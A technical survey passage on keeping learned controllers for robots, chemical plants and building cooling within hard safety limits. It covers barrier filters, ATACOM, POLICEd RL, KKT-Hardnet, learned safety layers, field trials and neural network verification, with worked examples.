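3. Requiring de/dt ≥ −2e gives a ≤ 4d − 4v.

At a distance of 0.2 metres and a speed of 0.3 metres per second, the robot must brake at 0.4 metres per second squared or more, even though it is still below its speed limit of 0.4 metres per second. The guarantee now also requires e ≥ 0 at the start, which means the robot must start slowly enough for its distance.

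At 0.4 metres per second, the required braking is 0.8 metres per second squared. If the motor can brake at only 0.5, no valid command exists and the guarantee no longer applies. The robot could still stop in time, because braking at 0.5 takes only 0.16 metres, but the chosen barrier doesn't account for the motor's braking limit.

A better choice is the distance minus the stopping distance, h = d − v²/(2b), where b is the strongest available braking. Under full braking, the distance and the stopping distance shrink equally fast, so dh/dt is zero, the barrier condition holds, and a valid command always exists. In the example, h is 0.04 metres and the condition requires braking of at least 0.4, which the motor can deliver. The braking backups for robot arms also depend on knowing the strongest available braking.

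The stopping distance is easy to write down for a single joint or a car on a straight road, but not for an arm with seven joints or a drone that must tilt before it can brake. Researchers still regard building barriers that respect actuator limits as an open problem. Barriers can also conflict even when each can be satisfied alone, for example when two obstacles close in on a robot from opposite sides. Wong and colleagues let the designer rank the constraints, so that a constraint is violated only to satisfy one of higher priority. This makes the outcome of a conflict predictable but does not prevent the violation.

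### ATACOM: acting along a constraint surface

A barrier filter corrects the network's commands when they are unsafe. ATACOM ("acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold") instead changes what the network's outputs mean. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) develops the theory behind ATACOM and reports tests on a robot that plays air hockey.

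For a constraint of the form k(s) ≤ 0, where s is the state, ATACOM adds a *slack variable* μ ≥ 0, which measures the remaining room, and rewrites the constraint as k(s) + μ = 0. In the wall example, k is minus the distance to the wall and μ is the distance. The pairs of state and slack that satisfy the equation form a surface. Every point on it corresponds to a safe state, so the machine stays safe as long as the pair moves along the surface.

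The slack needs its own rule of motion, or it could pass zero. Liu and colleagues let it change at the rate α(μ)·w, where w is an artificial command within fixed bounds and α(μ) is a function that falls to zero with μ. The slack therefore slows down as it runs out and cannot reach zero in finite time. At every step, the program combines three terms:

(u, w) = −J⁺ψ − λJ⁺c + Bz

Here c is k(s) + μ, ψ is the rate at which c would change without any command, J describes how the two commands change c, and J⁺ is its generalised inverse. The first term cancels the drift. The second pulls the state back if it has left the surface, with a strength λ that the designer chooses. The columns of B are the directions that leave c unchanged, and the network's output z sets how far to go in each of them.

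For a velocity-controlled robot facing the wall, the drift is zero and the third term multiplies the network's output by α(μ)/√(1 + α(μ)²). If α(μ) = 2μ, an output of 1 metre per second produces a speed of 0.89 metres per second at a distance of 1 metre, 0.37 at 0.2 metres and 0.10 at 5 centimetres. Motion along the wall stays the same. The program needs only matrix operations and no solver, and the gradient is easy to compute.

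#### What the theorem assumes

- A: the equations of motion are exact and linear in the command, the state stays in a bounded region, the constraints are differentiable, and at least one state is safe. The command can influence all constraints that are at their limits independently, so there are never more of these than commands. A command within the actuator limits always solves the equation for motion along the surface, and the program updates its correction continuously.
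- X: all network outputs, including random ones during training.
- P: a machine that starts in the safe region stays there, and one that starts slightly outside approaches it over time.

The assumption about independent influence fails for position limits on an acceleration-controlled machine, because the command does not influence the constraint's rate of change. Liu and colleagues solve this as described for barriers, by replacing the position limit with a combined limit on position and speed.

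A second theorem allows for disturbances and errors in the equations, as long as their size stays below a known bound ω. It guarantees only that the machine stays close to the surface, with a violation of at most about ω/λ times the steepest slope of the constraint. With ω = 0.05 metres per second, λ = 10 per second and a slope of 1, that is 5 millimetres. Raising λ reduces this limit on the violation, but a strong correction will overshoot if a slow control loop holds it for too long.

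#### Moving obstacles

Moving obstacles add to the drift, so the program needs their velocities. Liu and colleagues simulated a robot that drives straight for its target while ATACOM steers it around 2, 6 or 10 obstacles. They tested ATACOM with exact velocities, with velocities estimated from noisy positions, and with every obstacle treated as stationary. The table covers obstacles moving in circles and gives the share of 1,000 episodes in which the robot reached its target in time without a collision.

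| Top speed of obstacles, relative to the robot | Obstacles | Exact velocities | Estimated velocities | Treated as stationary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 100% | 99% | 87% |
| 50% | 10 | 100% | 93% | 55% |
| 100% | 2 | 100% | 95% | 87% |
| 100% | 10 | 90% | 64% | 34% |
| 150% | 2 | 98% | 92% | 84% |
| 150% | 10 | 87% | 58% | 24% |

The failures with exact velocities occurred when the theorem's assumptions did not hold. A robot cannot always escape an obstacle faster than itself, and among ten obstacles it can reach a position where no command avoids all of them. ATACOM computes each command from the current step alone, so it does nothing to keep the robot out of such situations. Liu and colleagues consider estimated velocities nearly as good as exact ones when obstacles are few or slow, but with ten obstacles as fast as the robot, results were 26 percentage points worse with estimates.

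#### A quadrotor, compared with a barrier filter

In another simulation, a small quadrotor followed a target along a figure of eight between walls, with random disturbances. ATACOM had a larger share of safe training episodes than a barrier filter with a quadratic program, and disturbances affected it less. Liu and colleagues attribute this to how ATACOM reduces commands gradually near the boundary, while the filter changes a command only when it breaks the barrier condition. That explanation is plausible, but a barrier filter with a smaller α or an extra margin would also correct commands earlier, so the result may depend on tuning. The saving in computing time was only 7 minutes in a 5-hour training run, because the learning algorithm took most of the time.

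#### Air hockey with a wrong model

The most informative simulation had a KUKA arm hit a puck into the opponent's goal. The arm had to satisfy 21 constraints: 14 joint limits, five limits that kept its hand at the right height and away from the edges of the table, and two that kept its elbow and wrist above the table. Liu and colleagues deliberately gave ATACOM wrong values for the arm's top speed, ranging from 50% to 150% of the true speed, and trained five networks for each value.

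When ATACOM overestimated the arm's top speed, it sometimes issued commands the arm could not follow. The arm's own controller capped them at the true limit, and violations became more frequent. Underestimates generally led to fewer violations, but the arm hit the puck more slowly and scored less often. An engineer who is unsure of a motor's top speed should therefore use a low estimate.

Even with the correct top speed, the arm broke at least one constraint in 0.1% of training episodes. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to ATACOM updating its commands only 50 times a second, whereas the theorem assumes continuous updates, and to the arm not following the commanded speeds exactly. Neither cause contradicts the theorem, but both are present in every real robot.

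#### Learning on the real arm

The trained network scored in 87% of simulated attempts but only 12% of attempts on a real KUKA arm. To score, the arm must strike the puck in a precise direction, and both the arm and the puck moved a little differently than in simulation. The drop was in task success rather than safety. A constraint layer can let a policy keep learning on the real robot without damaging the robot, but it does not make the policy good at its task.

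Liu and colleagues first ran 100 episodes without changing the policy and used the data to retrain the part of the program that estimates future reward. They then trained both the policy and this estimator for 3,000 episodes over about 24 hours, while a second robot put the puck back after each attempt. After 500 episodes the policy was worse than at the start, but after 3,000 it scored in 71% of 100 test attempts. A conventional planning program scored in 30%, although it hit the puck harder, at 1.23 metres per second compared with 0.97. The largest constraint violation in the tests was close to but not exactly zero, as expected from the theorem with disturbances.

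In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran an earlier version of ATACOM on another real robot, a TIAGo++, which has wheels and arms. It brought a cup of water to a person who was looking at a phone. The robot kept the cup upright and avoided the person, who reached across the table for an orange. A neural network computed the distance to the person's body, since simple shapes describe a moving human poorly. The list under A must then also include the accuracy of this second network.

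#### Letting the robot back away

Near a wall, ATACOM slows a robot moving away by the same factor as one moving closer. At 5 centimetres, an output of 1 metre per second away from the wall produces only 0.10 metres per second. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) remove this effect in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their program first cancels the drift, then applies each constraint only if the network's output would bring the robot closer to that constraint's limit.

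The original guarantee still holds if the model is perfect. In simulated air hockey and drone flight, the networks learned faster and usually performed better in the end. Violations stayed near zero and were mostly no more frequent than before. On the simulated KUKA arm, the faster movements may cause small violations because the model leaves out the motors' torques and the arm's own controller. Magliano and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a real robot.

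### POLICEd RL: shaping the network near the boundary

Barrier filters and ATACOM both need the machine's equations. *POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) needs neither these equations nor a filter at runtime. Its constraint is a single linear inequality on the state, Cs ≤ d. The method uses a buffer just inside the limit, where Cs is between d − r and d. If the policy never lets Cs increase in this buffer, the machine cannot cross it.

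An ordinary network could behave well at every tested point of the buffer and badly somewhere in between. Bouvier and colleagues use an existing technique called POLICE, which adjusts the network's internal offsets so that its output is an exactly linear function of the state (plus a constant) throughout a chosen region. With a linear policy, checking the corners of the buffer is almost enough. The machine itself need not be linear, but the buffer must be small enough for a linear approximation to predict the rate of change of Cs to within some error ε. The proof then has three steps:

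1. At each corner, require the real machine to reduce Cs at a rate of at least 2ε. The linear approximation then reduces it at a rate of at least ε there.
2. Every point in the buffer is a weighted average of the corners. Since the approximation and the policy are both linear, the approximation also reduces Cs at a rate of at least ε at every point.
3. The real machine differs from the approximation by at most ε, so Cs never increases in the buffer.

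With commands at fixed intervals, the buffer must also be wider than the largest possible step, or the machine could jump across it. The guarantee has these parts:

- A: the machine reacts to a command in the same way every time, the constraint has relative degree 1, the estimates of ε and of the largest step are high enough, and training has reached the required rate at every corner.
- X: all safe starting states, as long as the machine stays in the region of states that the designer considered.
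- P: Cs ≤ d at all times.

A constraint layer's guarantee holds for any weights, but this method's guarantee depends on training. The linear region is built in, but the controller must learn to push the machine away from the limit there, and training may fail. Bouvier and colleagues also estimate ε from random samples, and if the estimate is too low, the theorem doesn't apply. The number of corners doubles with each state variable, so a box with 10 variables has 1,024 corners and one with 30 has about a billion.

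They first tested the method on a simulated cart that balances a pole. Once the pole leaned by 0.1 to 0.2 radians, it was not allowed to tip any further. The network met the corner condition after 1,180 episodes, while an ordinary network with the same penalties never met it across the whole buffer. The theorem covers only motion within that range of angles, so it does not rule out the pole entering the range while already falling.

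The second test was a simulated arm with seven joints that had to reach a target without passing through a forbidden surface. The command was a change in joint angles, so the arm's inertia played no role. Each method ran for 500 episodes.

| Method | Reached the target without a violation | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| POLICEd RL | 93.4% | 100% |
| Learned barrier function (PPO-Barrier) | 86.2% | 86.2% |
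| Budget for expected violations (CPO) | 2.0% | 89.9% |
| Penalties only | 12.0% | 28.4% |
| POLICEd RL, trained without penalties | 41.6% | 41.6% |

The last row shows how much the guarantee depends on training. Without penalties, the network was just as linear in the buffer, but it was not trained to steer away from the surface, and it broke the constraint in more than half of the episodes.

The restriction to relative degree 1 rules out position limits on machines that have to be braked. In *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems*, Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024) extend the method to such limits by using the linear region to remove the machine's momentum before it reaches the limit. They tested this version on the pole and on a simulated space shuttle landing, again assuming that the machine reacts the same way every time.

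### Filtering in training only: a humanoid on stairs

Yang and colleagues also remove the filter after training and run the network alone, but they have no proof that the resulting policy is safe. During training in simulation, a barrier filter corrects each unsafe command, and the reward penalises the network for commands that needed correction. To measure the effect of each part, they trained a simulated point robot to reach a goal among obstacles and tested each version in 1,000 random layouts.

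| Training | Success with the filter in use | Success without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed after training, a network that had trained with the filter alone did worse than one that had never had a filter. Training had not taught it to avoid unsafe commands, because the filter always corrected them. The penalty accounts for most of the improvement. Adding the filter to the penalty raised success by less than one percentage point, which could be chance. The filter made a clearer difference when the researchers added random errors to the robot's motion, raising success from 87.6% to 91.7%, and it also prevented collisions during training.

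Yang and colleagues then applied the method to a Unitree G1 humanoid. For obstacles, h was the distance to the nearest one, which the robot measured with a camera. For stairs, it was the distance between the swinging foot and the front of the next step, so that the robot wouldn't catch its toes. The trained network controlled the 12 leg joints 50 times a second. The real robot walked around obstacles even when its operator told it to walk into them, and it climbed stairs indoors and outdoors without seeing them. It managed steps 30 centimetres high, but a network trained without the barrier stumbled on them.

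The real robot ran without the filter because its estimates of its position and speed are noisy, and a filter that relies on them can make the wrong correction. That is a reasonable choice, but it means nothing on the robot enforces the barrier condition. The hardware tests were demonstrations without failure counts. In the simpler simulation, about 7% of runs without the filter failed.

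## Chemical plants, cooling and other physical processes

Engineers constrain a robot arm because it can exceed its torque limit or hit a wall. Chemical plants and heating systems have similar limits, but a network that models them should also satisfy physical laws, which the real process cannot break. For example, when a pipe splits in two, the two outflows must add up to the inflow. A network that predicts the outflows can easily violate this rule, because ordinary training doesn't enforce it.

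Constraints can be *physical laws* or *operating limits*. A prediction that breaks a physical law, such as the conservation of mass or energy, must be wrong. The operator sets the operating limits, such as the highest temperature or pressure allowed in a reactor, and the plant can exceed them. Physical laws should therefore constrain a network's predictions, and operating limits its commands.

### Making a prediction add up

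Suppose 10 kilograms of liquid flow into a junction each second, and a network predicts outflows of 6.2 and 4.1, which add up to 10.3. Projection onto the mass balance subtracts half of the excess from each outflow, giving 6.05 and 3.95.

The corrected values satisfy the balance, but both may still be wrong. If the true outflows are 7 and 3, the errors are 0.8 and 1.1 before the correction and 0.95 each after it. If the true outflows are 6.2 and 3.8, the first predicted value was exactly right and the correction makes it wrong. The combined error falls in both cases because the true pair satisfies the balance, and projection never moves a point further from an allowed one. Here the sum of the squared errors falls by 0.045 for any true values that satisfy the balance.

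The guarantee has this form:

- A: the measured inflow is correct, and nothing leaks or accumulates in the junction.
- X: all network outputs.
- P: the predicted outflows add up to the inflow.

If the meter reads 10 when the real inflow is 10.3, the same correction can turn a perfect prediction into a wrong one.

### KKT-Hardnet: balances that are not linear

A linear balance needs only a formula, but many balances contain products. The amount of a substance that leaves a distillation column in one stream is the stream's flow times the substance's share of it, and a network may have to predict both. Iftakher, Golder and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints*, built KKT-Hardnet for such cases. The name refers to the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which the nearest allowed point normally has to satisfy. For a raw output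 ŷ, an equation h(y) = 0 and an inequality g(y) ≤ 0, they are:

1. y − ŷ + μ∇h(y) + ν∇g(y) = 0. The correction may only push perpendicular to the constraints, and the numbers μ and ν set how far.
2. h(y) = 0 and g(y) + s = 0, where the slack s is the room left before the inequality's limit.
3. ν ≥ 0, s ≥ 0 and νs = 0. The inequality pushes only when there is no room left.

The third condition is awkward for an equation solver, so Iftakher and colleagues replace it with the equivalent equation ν + s − √(ν² + s²) = 0. There are now as many equations as unknowns, and the network's last layer solves them with Newton's method, which uses a series of straight-line approximations like those in HardNet++.

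Suppose the second outlet of the junction can carry at most 3.9 kilograms per second. The first condition gives y₁ = 6.2 − μ and y₂ = 4.1 − μ − ν. The solution is μ = ν = 0.1, which gives outflows of 6.1 and 3.9 kilograms per second and zero slack.

The method requires compatible, independent equations, and no more equations than outputs. With curved constraints, it may find an allowed point that is not the nearest. P also holds only to within the solver's tolerance, and only if the solver converges in time.

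#### A simulated distillation column

Iftakher and colleagues tested the method on a column that separates the refrigerant R-410A into its two components, R-32 and R-125. The data came from Aspen Plus, a process simulator. The network predicted nine quantities, mainly the flows and compositions of the two product streams, from two feed rates and the reflux ratio (how much condensed product flows back into the column for each unit drawn off). Six equations connect these quantities: a balance for the total flow, one for each refrigerant, two that make the shares in each stream add up to 1, and the definition of the reflux ratio. A second experiment enforced only the four equations that are linear in the outputs, omitting the two refrigerant balances.

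| Equations | Network | Mean squared error | Mean violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | Unconstrained | 0.00000004 | 0.24 |
| All six | With a penalty | 0.087 | 0.025 |
| All six | KKT-Hardnet | 0.11 | 0.00000002 |
| Four linear | Unconstrained | 0.00019 | 0.0069 |
| Four linear | With a penalty | 0.00065 | 0.011 |
| Four linear | KKT-Hardnet | 0.00015 | 0.00000009 |

With all six equations enforced, KKT-Hardnet satisfied the balances, but its typical error was about 1,700 times that of the unconstrained network. The unconstrained network (first row) matched the data almost perfectly but still violated the equations, so the data must violate them too, which would explain the larger error. Iftakher and colleagues mention that raw data may not satisfy known physics, but they report that these data satisfy the four linear equations almost exactly, which leaves the two refrigerant balances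 as the source of the mismatch. A simulator of this kind solves such balances itself, so the equations as enforced are more likely to be wrong than the data, perhaps because of inconsistent units.

Whatever the cause, a hard constraint that doesn't match the data forces the network away from the data on every input. With the four linear equations, which do match, KKT-Hardnet had the lowest error, 23% below that of the unconstrained network. (The unconstrained network's own error differs about 5,000-fold between the two experiments, so comparisons make sense only within each.)

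#### Operating limits on a prediction

Another test of KKT-Hardnet shows that enforcing a constraint can make predictions less accurate when the true values violate it. The network had to learn x² for x between 1 and 2, but its output could not exceed x. The true values are above x everywhere except at x = 1. KKT-Hardnet satisfied the constraint but had a mean squared error of 0.99, compared with 0.03 for the unconstrained network.

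The example is artificial, but an engineer could make the same mistake by applying a reactor's limit of 180 degrees to the output of a network that predicts the reactor's temperature. The network would never predict a temperature above 180 degrees, even if the reactor was heating toward 200, so the operators would get no warning.

A production plan can involve both physical laws and limits that people set. In a blending problem that Iftakher and colleagues also tested, three feeds with 3%, 1% and 2% sulphur go into two products that may contain at most 2.5% and 1.5% sulphur. The first two feeds have to share a tank. The flow and sulphur balances are physical laws, while people set the product specifications. The average violation was 551 for the unconstrained network, 29 for the network with a penalty and 0.00001 for KKT-Hardnet. KKT-Hardnet's squared error was 36% higher than the unconstrained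 network's.

### When the law is only available as a simulator

Sometimes engineers trust a simulator but have no compact equation to enforce. *Guaranteed Conformance of Neurosymbolic Models to Natural Constraints* (Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) starts from a network that learned a car's motion from real driving data. The network predicted that a car at rest with no throttle would drift away.

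Sridhar and colleagues divide the possible inputs into small cells, sample the trusted model in each cell to find the range of its outputs, and clip the network's prediction to that range. If the trusted model's output changes by at most 2 units per unit of input and a cell is 0.1 wide, the clipped prediction is within 0.2 of the trusted model. They prove that clipping adds only a limited error, which shrinks as the cells get smaller. With the clipped predictions, the car stayed at rest. But the guarantee covers only agreement with the trusted model, so any mistake in that model carries over to the predictions.

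### Learning how a command changes the temperature

To enforce an operating limit on a temperature, a controller has to predict what each command will do to it. The safety layer by Dalal and colleagues learns this from logged data. Its model is

c′ ≈ c + g(s)ᵀu

where c is the monitored quantity now, c′ is its value at the next step, u is the command, and g(s) contains the sensitivities to each part of the command. A small network computes these sensitivities from the state s.

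Suppose a server room is at 26.0 degrees and must stay at or below 26.5. The command changes the fan speed and the opening of a cooling valve, each in units of ten percentage points, and the learned sensitivities are −0.3 and −0.4 degrees per unit. The policy outputs −2 and −1.5, which would save energy. The predicted rise is 1.2 degrees, which is 0.7 too much. The projection formula divides this excess by the sum of the squared sensitivities, 0.25, and gets 2.8. It then raises each command by 2.8 times the size of its sensitivity, to −1.16 and −0.38. The predicted temperature is now exactly 26.5 degrees.

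If the true sensitivities are 50% larger, the room reaches 26.75 degrees. The model also has no term for changes that happen without a command. If the servers themselves warm the room by another 0.3 degrees, the temperature reaches 27.05. The guarantee therefore depends on the learned model:

- A: the model's error is at most ε, the program uses a limit that is lower by ε, some command satisfies every limit, and at most one limit needs correcting at a time.
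- X: all network outputs, in states where the error bound holds.
- P: the monitored quantity is within its limit at the next step.

Training g does not provide ε. Dalal and colleagues also found that a smaller prediction error does not necessarily make a better safety layer. When they collected data by repeating one random command throughout each episode, the model predicted more accurately than when they used a new random command at every step, but the safety layer worked less well. Average accuracy on logged data is therefore a poor substitute for the bound that the guarantee needs. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) mentions algorithms that bound the largest error of learned power-system models, but they measure that error against the grid's equations rather than the grid itself.

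Data-centre cooling motivated the work, but the experiments simulated simple moving objects. In two tasks, the policy set the velocity of a ball that had to follow a target inside an interval or a cube. In the other two, it fired the thrusters of a spaceship between walls. Dalal and colleagues chose the ball because temperatures respond to commands in a similar way, and the spaceship because pumped water has inertia. They trained the model on 1,000 episodes of random commands, then trained ten policies per task. No policy with the layer broke a constraint. When they replaced the layer with penalties near the walls, policies still committed many violations at all six widths of the penalty zone, and no policy learned the spaceship tasks without the layer.

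### Heating, cooling and gas processing in practice

#### One house, two controllers

*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) describes its constraints in more detail than most field tests do. The researchers controlled the heat pump of an occupied house in Indiana with reinforcement learning for one month, and with a conventional planner that uses a model of the house for another. The learned controller also planned with a model, but it kept adjusting its model and priorities from data. Each controller sent the thermostat a new target temperature once an hour.

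Both controllers had two hard constraints. A final check rejected target temperatures below 17 degrees, and the planned heating power had to stay between fixed bounds. The power constraint covered only the plan, because the thermostat accepted only temperatures and the heat pump's own controls set the actual power, which sometimes differed significantly from the plan. The 17-degree floor guarantees only the target, so the house could still get colder if the heat pump failed. Mulayim and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the floor kept the house from reaching unsafe temperatures whatever the policy did.

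Compared with constant targets, the learned controller saved 20.9% of the energy (margin of error 3% to 38%) and the conventional one saved 18.1% (4% to 31%). Part of the saving came from a colder house, which averaged 18.3 degrees with the learned controller and 19.9 with constant targets. After correcting for indoor temperature, the learned controller saved 8.0% and the conventional one 11.3%. The occupants reported discomfort three times under the learned controller, so a policy can satisfy its hard constraints and still make a house uncomfortable.

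The learned model also broke a physical law. Its estimate of how much sunlight warms the house drifted below zero, which would mean that sunlight cools the house. One added constraint keeping the estimate from going below zero would have prevented this. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) recommends such physical constraints for models of cooling plants, such as requiring that predicted cooling power never fall when the heat load rises.

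#### Larger buildings and data centres

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes trials from 2022 in which a learned policy chose settings for the cooling systems of two commercial buildings, with energy savings of 9% and 13%. The controller was built so that its commands always stayed within their limits, but it could only predict whether future sensor readings would stay within theirs. If it found no safe command, it returned control to the building's existing program.

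*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (2026) uses a filter to make a building keep its commitments to adjust its electricity use for the grid, which the policy sometimes broke without the filter. The filter reduced performance only slightly, but the commitments themselves increased thermal discomfort.

For data centres, *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites energy savings of 14% to 21% from a policy trained on past data and run in a working facility. Research on enforcing limits there uses familiar methods. *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025) describes a quadratic program based on thermodynamic models and reports fewer violations rather than none. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) combines projection with a trial of each policy in a simulated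 copy of the facility. The trial can catch a bad policy before it does damage, but only under the conditions simulated. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), correcting unsafe commands prevents far more overheating than penalties do, though the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from real facilities.

#### A gas plant

The Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2025) installed several reinforcement learning agents at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia to control the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. Yokogawa trained and evaluated the agents on a simulator, then connected them to the plant's existing control system to use its safety functions. In initial results, the plant used 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gases) and about 5% less electricity.

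The announcement gives no counts of violations and describes no constraint layer. The protection it describes comes from the surrounding control system, which would work the same way with any other controller. This arrangement is sensible, but it makes the installation evidence for the value of learned control rather than for hard constraints inside a network. Learned control is no longer confined to trials. Yokogawa (2023) reported that an agent controlled a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant for almost a year before the plant's owner officially adopted it. In November 2026, Yokogawa made such control a standard function of its plant control system (Yokogawa, 2026).

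### Slow processes compared with robots

A controller that acts once an hour has 3.6 million times as long to compute each command as one that acts 1,000 times a second. A conventional solver needed ten seconds on Πnet's test problems, which is too slow for a robot's motors but fast enough for hourly control of a house. Stopping a solver early is much less of a concern at this pace, because the program has time to compute a full projection, check the result, and simulate several hours ahead before it sends a command.

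The equations for these processes are usually less certain than those for a robot arm. A manufacturer can measure the mass of an arm's links, but the heat flow through an old house depends on its walls, the wind and whether someone opens a window. Mulayim and colleagues fitted the same simple thermal model to one house in two ways, and one estimate of the house's resistance to heat loss was almost twice the other. With that much uncertainty, a limit on the future temperature needs a wide margin or can only be guaranteed with some probability.

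Delays increase the margin needed, as a robot's stopping distance does. If a room warms by 0.1 degrees a minute and extra cooling takes 20 minutes to have an effect, the temperature rises another 2 degrees after the command. A layer that predicts only one minute ahead would intervene far too late. Communication can also fail, and a constraint on a command doesn't help if the command doesn't arrive. In the Indiana house, outages interrupted the learned controller five times, for about seven days in total.

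Finally, many processes can't be made safe by stopping them. A robot arm that halts away from people is usually safe, but a server room without cooling overheats. The fallback is usually an older, less efficient controller that keeps the process running. It can keep the temperature within its limit only if it takes over early enough.

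## Proving that an already trained controller obeys its limits

Most of the guarantees so far depend on an addition to the network, such as a projection, a braking check or a barrier filter. Verification instead checks a trained network without changing it. The verifier looks for a counterexample, an input in the given set that leads to a forbidden output, or proves that none exists.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, a network that receives five measurements about an approaching aircraft, such as its distance and speed, and chooses one of five advisories for the pilot. One required property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and coming closer. Testing can't establish this because too many inputs fit that description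 to try them all.

### Bounding the output over a whole region

Suppose a small network computes a torque u, in newton-metres, from a joint's angular distance x to its target, in radians:

h₁ = ReLU(8x + 4), h₂ = ReLU(8x − 4), u = h₁ − h₂

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. The torque limit is 10, and x can be anything from −1 to 1. The simplest verifiers carry the lowest and highest possible values through the network:

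1. 8x + 4 lies between −4 and 12, so h₁ lies between 0 and 12.
2. 8x − 4 lies between −12 and 4, so h₂ lies between 0 and 4.
3. u is therefore at least 0 − 4 = −4 and at most 12 − 0 = 12.

These bounds are correct but loose. A torque of 12 would require h₁ to be 12 while h₂ is 0, but h₁ reaches 12 only at x = 1, where h₂ is 4. The true torque never exceeds 8. Since the upper bound is above the limit of 10, the calculation neither proves the limit nor finds a violation. The verifier has to split the region and repeat the calculation for each piece:

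| Range of x | h₁ | h₂ | Bounds on u |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0 to 4 | 0 | 0 to 4 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 4 to 8 | 0 | 4 to 8 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 8 to 10 | 0 to 2 | 6 to 10 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 10 to 12 | 2 to 4 | 6 to 10 |

The upper bound is at most 10 on every piece, so the limit holds for every x from −1 to 1. But splitting takes much more computation as the number of inputs grows. Dividing each input's range into four pieces makes 1,024 boxes for five inputs and about a million for ten.

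A verifier can also split the inputs by which neurons are active. Between 0.5 and 1, neither 8x + 4 nor 8x − 4 is negative, so ReLU leaves both unchanged and u is exactly (8x + 4) − (8x − 4) = 8. Wherever no neuron switches on or off, the network is a linear function plus a constant, and linear programming finds its exact maximum. This is difficult because N neurons can have up to 2ᴺ on/off patterns.

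The resulting guarantee has this form:

- A: the verifier is correct, and the network on the machine computes the same function as the one that the verifier checked.
- X: all inputs in the region.
- P: the output lies within the limits.

A proof about a neural network may not hold for the controller that actually runs. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that verifiers work on a copy of the network in a standard file format, and that proofs may use exact real numbers while the running network rounds its results. A separate program also converts physical measurements into the network's inputs, and a proof about the network alone doesn't cover mistakes in that conversion.

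### Following the loop step by step

A bound on the torque doesn't limit the joint's position. To prove a position limit, a verifier can follow the closed loop, starting each step from all the states the previous step could have produced. The exact set is usually too complicated to compute, so tools use a simpler set that contains it. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) stresses that this simpler set must be as tight as possible.

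Interval arithmetic can fail to prove that a controller obeys its limits even when it does. Suppose a joint's next position is x + u, where x is its current position and the network outputs u = −x/2, so that the distance to the target halves at every step. If x starts between −1 and 1, then u lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and adding the two intervals gives a next position between −1.5 and 1.5. The true range is −0.5 to 0.5. The calculated range is too wide because the addition ignores the fact that u always has the opposite sign to x. The bounds grow by half at every step, so with a position limit of 2 radians the proof fails at the second step. After ten steps the bounds are about −58 and 58, while the real joint is within 0.001 radians of its target. Better tools track how x and u depend on each other, which slows the growth of the error but doesn't always stop it.

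### What complexity theory rules out

Better software can't remove all of these difficulties. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, study the problem for a single pass through a ReLU network. Linear inequalities describe the allowed inputs and the forbidden outputs, and the problem is to decide whether any allowed input produces a forbidden output. They prove that this is NP-complete, repairing gaps in an earlier proof by Guy Katz and colleagues. The result has two parts:

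- The problem is in NP, which means that every "yes" has a short justification that a computer can check quickly. Here it is a list of which neurons are on and which are off. Given the list, the network is linear, and linear programming can quickly check whether a suitable input exists.
- The problem is NP-hard, which means that it is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. The proof builds networks that encode logical formulas, so that a forbidden output is possible exactly when some choice of true and false satisfies the formula. A single hidden layer and a single output are enough.

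Unless P = NP, then, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. (P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.) This limit concerns the worst case, and many networks are much easier to verify. Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed bound. Verification is still an active field. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams ran their tools on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks in that year's edition of the annual competition.

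*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves that it is undecidable whether a closed loop that may run forever ever reaches a given set of states, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. This holds even if the machine simply adopts the network's command as its next state, and even if the network has only three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers and the loop starts from a single known state.

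The proof uses simple programs with two counters. Each line adds one to a counter, subtracts one, or jumps to another line if a counter is zero. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it eventually stops. Schilling and Zimmermann build a network that takes the current line number and the two counters and outputs their values after one more instruction. Running the closed loop therefore runs the program, and the loop reaches the state "stop" exactly when the program stops. An algorithm that could always predict whether the loop reaches that state could also decide whether the program stops, so no such algorithm exists. The same obstacle limits proofs about computer programs in general.

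The theorem rules out less than it may seem to, because it relies on counters that can grow without limit and on exact arithmetic. If the whole state had a fixed number of bits, a computer could in principle check every state, although there would usually be far too many. If the machine is linear or switches between several linear modes, it is also decidable whether a violation occurs within any fixed number of steps. A program can check one step, then two, and so on, and will eventually find any violation, but if the system is safe the search never ends.

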